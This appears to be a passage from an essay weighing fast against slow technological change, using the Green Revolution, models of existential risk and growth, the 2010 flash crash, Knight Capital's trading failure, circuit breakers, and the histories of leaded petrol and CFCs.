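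The harvests also used far more water and fertiliser. World Food Prize figures for Asia show that grain production tripled between 1960 and 2000, while irrigated land doubled and fertiliser use rose from 2 million to 70 million tons. Indian farmers dug about 70,000 private wells in the 1969–70 season alone. *Satellite-based estimates of groundwater depletion in India* (Rodell, Velicogna and Famiglietti, 2009) used satellite measurements of gravity to calculate that three north-western states had lost 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater in six years. Irrigation without good drainage also waterlogged some fields and left salt in the soil.

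Haste does not explain most of this damage. Water tables in north-western India fell over decades, long enough for governments to act, but several states kept supplying farmers, an important group of voters, with free or very cheap electricity for their pumps. Some of the damage may be reversible, since drainage can restore salty soil and groundwater refills if people pump less, though deep reserves can take centuries to refill. A slower Green Revolution would also have harmed the environment. Gollin and his co-authors find that the new varieties reduced the amount of land used for farming, so a delay would probably have meant clearing more forest.

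### Danger per year and danger per step

When a country's harvest barely covers its needs, every monsoon brings some risk of famine, so each year of delay adds to the total risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of danger a "state risk", one that comes from being in a particular situation and grows with the time spent there. A "step risk" comes from moving to a new situation, as when a laboratory first tries a dangerous experiment. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), notes that a step risk does not generally depend on how long the step takes.

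Slowing down therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of risk. Suppose, for example, that a society must take ten technological steps to reach safety and faces a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year until it does. The steps take 50 years at full speed and 100 at half speed.

| What slowing down does to each step | Risk per step, full speed | Risk per step, half speed | Total risk, full speed | Total risk, half speed |
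|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes it no safer | 1% | 1% | 18% | 26% |
| Makes it much safer | 4% | 1% | 40% | 26% |

In the first row, halving the speed raises the total risk because the society spends another 50 years in danger without making any step safer. In the second row, people use the extra time to test each step properly, and the total risk falls. The extra 50 years add about ten percentage points of risk, or about one for each of the ten steps, so slowing down is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of each step by more than that. Stopping altogether would remove the step risk, but the yearly risk would continue and add up to about 63% over 500 years.

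The result also depends on which yearly dangers technology can end. Natural disasters give little reason to hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, so a thousand-year delay would add at most about a 0.1% chance of extinction. The exposure argument justifies haste only if the dangers people have already created, such as nuclear arsenals, are larger and there is good reason to expect later technology to reduce them.

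According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his book, Bostrom considers the present yearly risks low compared with the step risk from AI, and this is one of his main reasons for thinking fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. The discussion also notes that speed looks better to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, since most of them will die within a century and advanced technology might save some.

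### A model in which growth leads to safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn the exposure argument into mathematics. In their simplest model, the yearly danger *δ* depends only on the level of technology *A*. The total danger from now on is

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

where *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances. Dividing by the speed gives the time spent at each level, so a society that moves twice as fast through every level accumulates half the danger. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−*X*). If *X* is 0.4, this chance is 67%, and doubling the speed raises it to 82%.

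In this model, faster progress can temporarily raise the yearly danger but not the total. If technology never becomes safe enough for *X* to be finite, catastrophe is certain at any ordinary speed, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. Stopping at any level of technology that carries some danger also makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might then be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

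The simple model gives no reason to expect advanced technology to become safe. A second version supplies one by letting people give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for systems that detect new diseases. The yearly danger becomes

*δ* = *kA*^*α* *x*^*β*

where *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep and *k* is a constant. New technology raises the danger, and giving up consumption lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that *β* is larger than *α*, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all further growth on safety could reduce the danger.

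As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to pay more for safety. The danger first rises and later falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality. Permanent survival is possible only if doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of one more dollar by more than half, which fits most economists' estimates.

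In their example, technology grows by 2% a year, and the annual risk is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years. The long-term chance of survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, and a one-time risk of 1.1% from the leap itself would cancel the gain. At these values, the model therefore supports speed only weakly, even if all its assumptions hold.

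Some of those assumptions are demanding. The acceleration must be balanced, so that vaccines and disease detection arrive sooner along with the ability to engineer viruses, and safety policy must keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policy improves with time alone, dividing the danger from any given technology by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows more slowly than time, say as its square root, the total danger is finite and people may survive, but if it grows faster, say as time to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This is the extreme case of uneven acceleration, and it shows that the speed argument and the exposure argument disagree mainly about whether safety measures speed up along with everything else.

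The model also assumes that the yearly danger depends on the technology that exists, not on how fast people introduce more. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop this assumption, acceleration can increase or reduce the total danger. If doubling the speed doubles the yearly danger, the total stays the same because the danger lasts half as long, but if it quadruples the yearly danger, the total doubles. Good policy can make acceleration safer, especially when one measure protects against many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this part of their work as limited and expect other plausible models to give different answers.

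The version with policy has a single planner who chooses the best balance between consumption and safety. Rival governments may not behave that way. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people become. The nuclear arms race supports this, since the United States was the richest country when it built thousands of bombs. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but think the failure would have to be severe and long-lasting. Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper also allowed for a world in which danger grows so quickly with the economy, and research becomes so much harder, that nothing can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

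The danger from existing technology may fall over time even without new inventions. The American and Soviet governments set up their 1963 hotline with ordinary teletype machines, after the Cuban Missile Crisis taught them that they needed it. If people learn to handle existing technology more safely over time, a slower pace of change has a benefit that the simplest model leaves out.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds the data consistent with the claim that richer societies care more about safety. It treats that claim as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal. People who are already rich gain less from another increase in consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe.

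## Automated trading and crashes faster than people can react

Computers that trade shares can send orders in thousandths of a second, so prices can collapse and recover before anyone understands why. Automated trading is mainly an example of technology that operates fast, but trading firms also compete to make their systems faster, which keeps shortening the time people have to respond.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

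The best-known example began in the market for the "E-mini", a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Staff at two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in a joint report. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) quote the report's timeline and test parts of it against records of every E-mini trade.

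Bad economic news from Europe had already made the market nervous that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it would try to sell more as trading increased. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts using human traders and programs that took account of price.

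Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade many times a second and rarely hold anything for long. Around 2:41 they began to sell as well. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded about 27,000 contracts, nearly half the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings because they were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster even though few people wanted to buy and keep the contracts. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

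At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, stopped trading for five seconds. The safeguard is triggered when a chain of waiting orders would push the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and the exchange then reopened the market with an auction. The price stabilised and soon began to rise. The pause probably worked by letting offers to buy accumulate, because few people could have assessed the situation in five seconds.

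Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini turned. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal. The crash and recovery lasted 36 minutes, but the regulators did not publish their full findings until 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

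In a statement reproduced in *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), CME disputed those findings, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. That comparison doesn't settle much, because the program sold them within minutes, when few traders wanted to hold more. Kirilenko and his colleagues found that the combined holdings of the market's short-term traders never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. They also found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days, which suggests that their normal behaviour was enough to make the fall worse.

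In April 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash. They said he had placed large orders that gave a false impression of supply and demand, a practice called spoofing (MarketVoice, 2015). He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but the crash might still have happened without him. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, had concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The five-second pause worked even though nobody knew the cause of the crash, which is still disputed.

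### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost control of its software. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to an update of the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician did not install the new code on one of them, and no one checked the work. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new system reused the signal that had once activated that program.

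The old program had stopped sending orders once a customer's request was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades, without testing whether the program still worked. When the market opened at 9:30, the program therefore kept buying and selling after requests were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

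Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the old program, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. But the account mixed trades from several sources, which made the cause hard to find, and the monitoring screen was delayed and did not show the limit. The limit was not linked to the system that sent orders, so exceeding it did not stop the trading.

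Knight also had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the software while it was still trading and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old program on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

This is unusually clear evidence for the speed argument, because the people in charge wanted to stop the harm and had the authority to, but did not understand it in time. However, they had also neglected their controls. A 2010 SEC rule already required brokers to block erroneous orders before they reached the market. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a system traded on leftover test data, and it fixed that fault without reviewing its other systems. It paid a $12 million penalty under a settlement announced by the SEC (2013), in the first case the agency brought under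 the rule.

### Price spikes shorter than a second

Someone at Knight could have switched off the servers, but many smaller crashes end before anyone could do that. The data company Nanex found them while investigating the 2010 crash and called them "mini flash crashes". Nanex's founder and several physicists searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for more, and reported the results in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012). They published a later version as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013).

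The study counted an event when a share's price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all within less than 1.5 seconds. It found 18,520 such events, or at least a dozen per trading day, about equally divided between rises and falls. For comparison, it cites evidence that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate.

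The shortest events also followed a different statistical pattern. The sizes of events lasting at least a second fitted a power law, in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The power law no longer fitted when Johnson and colleagues included falls shorter than about 0.65 seconds or rises shorter than about 0.95 seconds. They interpret this as a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

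In their model, the change comes from crowding. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they choose from few possible strategies. If 100 traders share 16 strategies, about six will use each one and buy or sell together. With 1,024 strategies, most traders act differently and their orders partly cancel out. Doubling the number of traders doubles the typical price swing in the crowded market, but multiplies it by about 1.4 in the uncrowded one.

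*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) questions this explanation. It identifies 5,529 events in the shares of S&P 500 companies in 2007 and 2008. A single order moved the price by at least 0.5% in about 60% of them, and by enough to meet the 0.8% threshold in more than 40%. A person could have placed such an order, so most of these events do not require programs reacting to one another. However, the data recorded times only to the nearest second, which makes it harder to distinguish one large order from several very quick ones.

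Newer data also suggest a shortage of willing buyers and sellers. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) found 526 events in 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 100 such shares in 2021. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell typically widened before an event, a sign that traders had withdrawn their offers. The increase does not show a steady trend, because 444 of the 2021 events occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day, during a rush of buying that drove up several companies' share prices.

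These objections weaken the claim that machines cause the spikes, but a spike ends before people can intervene, whether a person or a machine started it. The harm is usually small but not always temporary. Braun and his co-authors found that in a quarter of the events the price change almost completely reversed after one trade, while in about 30% less than a fifth of it had reversed after a hundred trades. Most spikes affect only one company's shares, and none of these studies shows that spikes combine to cause a larger crisis. Johnson's group suggested such a link because the ten shares with the most spikes were those of financial companies, but the financial crisis could have made trading in those shares more erratic.

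### Automatic brakes

Regulators responded with automatic limits on trading. American exchanges had introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, but prices did not fall far enough to trigger them during the flash crash of May 2010. Within weeks, the SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares, which it later replaced with price bands.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it does |
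|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Stops share trading for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% |
| Price bands | A share reaches a limit, often 5% or 10% from its recent average price | Blocks trades beyond the limit and, if the price stays there for 15 seconds, pauses trading for five minutes |
| Pre-trade checks | A broker's order is too large, is clearly mispriced or would exceed the firm's financial limits | Rejects the order before it reaches the market |
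| Trade cancellation | A trade took place at a price far from recent ones | Reverses the trade afterwards |

The weakness of cancelling trades is that traders do not know in advance which ones will stand. In May 2010 the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from earlier prices, so someone who had sold at half price kept the loss. A firm that expects its trades to be cancelled may also stop buying during a crash, when buyers are most needed.

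The price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy led to heavy selling as the American market opened. The bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With many shares not trading, they could neither work out what the basket was worth nor make the offsetting trades, so they stopped buying the funds. One fund of consumer-goods companies fell 32% while the shares it held fell about 9%. When a fund reopened at a very low price, its bands moved down too, so a quick recovery could trigger another pause. The exchanges later changed how they reopened trading to reduce this problem.

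China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a new market-wide circuit breaker, which stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Once prices had fallen 5%, investors had a strong reason to sell before trading stopped for the day. The breaker ended trading early on two of its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators suspended the breaker that night.

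The American market-wide breakers worked more smoothly in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The S&P 500 reached the 7% limit on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. The index still fell 12% on 16 March. Investors had good reasons to think that the pandemic had made many companies worth less, and a pause could not change that. Trading pauses work best against falls caused by the trading process itself, as in May 2010.

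### A race that leaves everyone no further ahead

Brakes limit the damage from fast trading, but they don't reduce the reward for being faster. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that this reward exists because most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose the E-mini rises in Chicago. A fund that follows the same index is now worth more, but for an instant a trader in New York is still offering to sell it at the old price. That trader tries to cancel the offer while ten others try to accept it. If all eleven are equally fast, the cancellation has only a one in eleven chance of arriving first. Traders protect themselves against these losses by offering worse prices, so ordinary investors pay part of the cost.

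Firms therefore spend heavily on tiny speed advantages. One private cable, which cost $300 million, cut the round-trip time for a message between Chicago and the New York area by about three thousandths of a second (Romero, 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). To see the incentive in a simple case, two firms might split $10 million of profit equally, and each could buy a faster connection for $3 million. If only one buys, it takes all the profit and keeps $7 million, while its rival gets nothing. If both buy, they split the profit again and keep only $2 million each, instead of the $5 million they would have had without the connections. Both buy anyway, because each firm earns more by buying whether or not its rival does.

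Budish and his co-authors propose that exchanges collect orders and hold frequent auctions, for example every tenth of a second, in which everyone trades at the same price. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster would then benefit only from news that arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which is one thousandth of the time. Firms that noticed the same outdated price would have to outbid one another. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* describes this as turning competition on speed into competition on price. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues added that batching orders should attract more offers to buy and sell, making mini flash crashes less likely.

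Batch auctions would still be much too fast for people to react to, so the market would still need a way to pause trading. Nearly 8,000 auctions would have fitted into the thirteen minutes between the start of the fund company's sale and the pause in May 2010. Most large stock exchanges still trade one order at a time. They earn money by selling fast connections and data, and an exchange that changed alone could lose business to its rivals. This fits the version of the control argument in which those who profit from speed choose it.

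### Why the brakes could work

A circuit breaker shortens response time because officials choose the limit in advance. They can spend months on that choice, and a computer then applies it in a fraction of a second. People can therefore keep some control over a process much faster than they are, and the speed argument goes too far if it claims that they must always react in person. But they have to know in advance what to measure and how to stop safely. A price is easy to measure, and closing a market for a few minutes usually does little harm. Even so, the designers of the price bands did not foresee what would happen when hundreds of shares and funds paused together.

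The brakes also depended on an authority that could impose them on everyone. CME could stop trading in the E-mini because all of it took place on CME's own system. That afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares, but other exchanges kept trading them, and many orders went there instead. The SEC could fix this by setting one rule for all American exchanges. Rival governments had no such authority over them during the nuclear arms race. The waiting periods that some people propose for AI would also need an authority that could impose them on everyone.

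Most of the damage from the flash crash was also reversible, because prices recovered within the hour and the exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades. The exchanges let most of Knight's trades stand, however, and the firm survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million within days. It lost its independence the following year. But the money Knight lost went largely to the traders on the other side, and the rest of the market kept operating.

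## Leaded petrol and ozone-depleting gases, two slow harms with different outcomes

American health officials had about fifty years to deal with lead in petrol, whereas Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to understand a fault and needed longer. Scientists had predicted the harm from lead before drivers could buy the fuel. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damaged the ozone layer, came from the same inventor and some of the same companies, yet governments agreed to restrict them thirteen years after the first warning. Both harms were slow, so time alone cannot explain why governments acted faster on CFCs.

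### Two years to put lead into petrol

According to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Ohio added tetraethyl lead to the fuel of a test engine on 9 December 1921. The compound stopped "knock", the premature ignition of fuel that held back more powerful engines. Leaded petrol was on sale by early 1923. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, notes that it took two years to put lead into petrol and sixty to remove it.

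Physicians had known since Roman times that lead damages the brain. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. The Surgeon General forwarded the question, and Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who had discovered lead's use as a petrol additive, replied that the company had considered it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect.

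In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the lead additive for petrol died within days, some after hallucinations, and 35 others fell severely ill. At least six men had died at two other plants. New York banned leaded petrol. General Motors had paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, on terms that let the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, comment on and approve drafts of the report. The day after the fifth New Jersey worker died, the bureau announced that the public was in no danger.

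In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference that lasted less than seven hours. Ethyl's Frank Howard called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official whom Ethyl was secretly paying, argued that any harm would already have appeared after 27 months of sales.

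Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep investigating, but the Public Health Service never did the research.

The companies also hid an alternative. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol, which also prevents knock. By April 1925 he and his superior were telling newspapers that scientists knew of no substitute for lead, which Kovarik calls false in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*. Alcohol might still have been too expensive to compete, since Midgley thought making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. But about two dozen other industrial countries were already using additives other than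 lead, mostly alcohol, and no one at the conference discussed them.

Herbert Needleman later became one of the lead industry's main opponents, so his account is not neutral, but others agree with him on the essentials. *'Gift of God'*, a history of the dispute, also finds that the dangers were well known in the 1920s and that officials and scientists came under pressure to minimise them.

### Forty years of research under one man

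After 1926 the companies that made leaded petrol paid for nearly all the research on its safety. Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont gave $130,000 to found a laboratory in Cincinnati under the toxicologist Robert Kehoe. He also became an officer of General Motors and a consultant to DuPont. *Round and Round It Goes*, a history of childhood lead poisoning, describes American lead research from the 1920s as dominated by the industry, and by Kehoe in particular.

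Kehoe first compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. His critics pointed out that fumes could have reached everyone in the building. He then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village, found lead in them too, and treated this as confirmation. He assumed that the villagers had no exposure to man-made lead, and that an amount found in everyone must be harmless.

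According to Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, this work followed the rule that only hard evidence of harm counted, not conjecture. The rule was less scientific than it sounds, because the people who profited from leaded petrol also decided which studies to pay for. In 1936, when leaded fuel made up at least 70% of American petrol, the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising it.

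The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He had worked out the age of the Earth from traces of lead in minerals, which required keeping modern lead out of his samples, and he found it almost everywhere. In a 1965 paper he estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, according to Caltech. Needleman and Gee give his group's figure as about 600 times. On either figure, Kehoe's villagers were contaminated too, and he had mistaken a typical lead level for a natural one.

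A journal editor asked Kehoe to review the paper, and Kehoe recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson said that Ethyl's representatives then offered him research money in return for favourable results. He refused, and later lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

Lead emissions from European road traffic rose from about 31,000 tonnes a year in 1955 to 119,000 in 1975, doubling roughly every ten years. That was slow enough for almost any government to keep up with. A government that responded within five years would have limited the increase to about 40%, whereas a fifty-year delay would allow a 32-fold increase if the growth continued at that rate.

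### How the lead came out

General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 it announced that its new cars would have catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to comply with that year's Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the new cars needed unleaded petrol.

In December 1973, during the oil crisis, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol to protect health. The agency estimated that the change would require an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while the industry claimed a million in an advertisement. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1976, holding that under the Clean Air Act regulators should act before harm occurs.

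The strongest evidence about children came in 1979, when Needleman, now using public money, published a study that measured lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children. Those with the most lead scored about five points lower on intelligence tests, or four according to Sutton in *Chemistry World*. Industry representatives called the difference small, but because IQ scores form a bell curve, a fall in a whole population's average from 100 to 95 would raise the share of people below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8% and reduce the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1%.

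Between 1976 and 1980, American refiners halved their use of lead, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. The share of children under six with at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 78% in the late 1970s to 4.4% by the early 1990s.

European governments had much the same evidence but acted on it at different speeds. West Germany cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol in 1972 and again in 1976, and the cost to its economy later looked insignificant. Britain, home to Europe's largest factory for lead additives, kept postponing its own limits. When an official recommendation to move to lead-free petrol was published in April 1983, the British government accepted it within half an hour, after a well-funded public campaign and with an election approaching. West Germany then backed the change across Europe, mainly because it wanted catalytic converters to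 protect its dying forests.

Poorer countries took longest to stop using leaded petrol. Smithsonian Magazine reports that 117 countries were still using it less than twenty years before it was phased out. In 2010 Innospec, a leading maker of the additive, pleaded guilty in American and British courts to charges that included bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reports that Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

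The United Nations estimates that the worldwide phase-out of leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year, though this figure comes from modelling and could be far from the true number. The sociologist Michael McFarland and two colleagues calculated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, an average of nearly three per person and about six for those born in the late 1960s. Blood lead falls soon after exposure ends, but the damage to a child's brain is mostly permanent, and lead from old exhaust remains in city soil.

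More time would have done little good in the case of leaded petrol. Henderson and his allies understood the danger in 1925 but could not stop the sales. Ethyl and its owners had the power to do so but did not want to, and the Public Health Service, which might have settled the question, left the research to Ethyl. This fits Acemoglu and Johnson's account of the cotton mills, in which the harm came from choices made by those who profited.

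### Thirteen years from hypothesis to treaty

Midgley also developed CFCs, in 1928. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could kill a family if they leaked. CFCs were safer because they were neither flammable nor poisonous. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and plastic foam, and by the early 1970s world production was doubling about every six years, faster than lead emissions were growing.

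In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about where these gases went. Because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom then attacks ozone, the gas that shields life from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

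The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the hypothesis, but many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them. World production of CFCs stopped growing for several years, then climbed back to about its 1974 level by the mid-1980s as other uses expanded.

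In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors. The "ozone hole" was far worse than any model had predicted, and satellite images let the public see it.

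Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole. The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 its members agreed to eliminate them and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
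|---|---|---|
| First warning about general use | 1922 | 1974 |
| First lasting national cut | 1972 (West Germany) | 1978 (United States) |
| End of general use in the United States | 1995 | 1996 |
| End of general use worldwide | 2021 | 2010 |
| Years from warning to first lasting cut | 50 | 4 |
| Years from warning to worldwide end | 99 | 36 |

The ozone layer is healing slowly because the main CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected in their 2022 assessment that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Those dates assume countries keep to the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell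 again.

### Why governments acted sooner on CFCs

Having few producers makes it easier for them to resist change, and easier to reach an agreement once they are willing to change. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and people often credit the treaty's success to this because governments could negotiate with them. Even fewer companies made lead additives, which had helped them control the research.

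The profits from substitutes mattered more. DuPont made both lead additives and CFCs. It cut back its search for CFC substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as new limits became likely. It then supported an international agreement, which would create a market for more expensive replacements and apply to its competitors as well. DuPont had no similar prospect of profit from replacing lead. Needleman recalled a DuPont employee telling him at dinner, after a good deal of wine, that the company's economists expected petrol sales to level off and so it would not spend $100 million on a new additive. A conversation retold by an opponent is weak evidence, but it fits how the company behaved.

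CFC producers also had no scientist like Kehoe to dominate the research. Molina and Rowland worked at a university, and government agencies ran the satellites and the Antarctic station. The damage was easier to see, too. The ozone hole could be shown on a map, while a child who had lost five IQ points to lead looked like any other child and couldn't know what their IQ would have been without it.

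The treaty's design helped because it let governments begin with a modest cut in 1987 without knowing how bad the damage would become. Members had to review the science at least every four years, and they could vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, without ratifying a new treaty. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join.

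### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge called this later difficulty entrenchment.

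Lead in petrol was one of Collingridge's examples, and he supervised a thesis on it by McEvoy (1979). Once leaded petrol was common, carmakers designed engines that needed it and refiners built their plants around it. Removing the lead then meant changing millions of cars and hundreds of refineries, whereas in 1925 it would have meant closing a few factories. Collingridge described another obstacle, the domination of a research field by a few experts, which he called the "Kehoe problem".

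The early history of leaded petrol fits the dilemma less well, because several leading experts already knew enough in 1925 to oppose the fuel. CFCs fit the first half much better, because nobody in 1930 could have predicted their effect on ozone. By the 1970s they were in refrigerators and air conditioners around the world, yet industrial countries gave them up within about twenty years. Entrenchment makes a technology harder to abandon, and how much harder depends on the substitutes.

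Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that the dilemma is often milder in practice than it sounds. Regulation usually lags behind innovation but catches up, and he expects the worst delays when scientists discover a new way for something to cause harm, as with CFCs. CFCs look like an exception to this pattern when compared with leaded petrol, because the newly discovered harm brought a much faster response. His category includes familiar poisons that turn out to be dangerous at doses once thought safe, which covers part of the lead story, but not the events of 1925, when critics were already worried about small daily doses. Parson adds that letting regulation catch up later works only if the harm is not sudden or irreversible.

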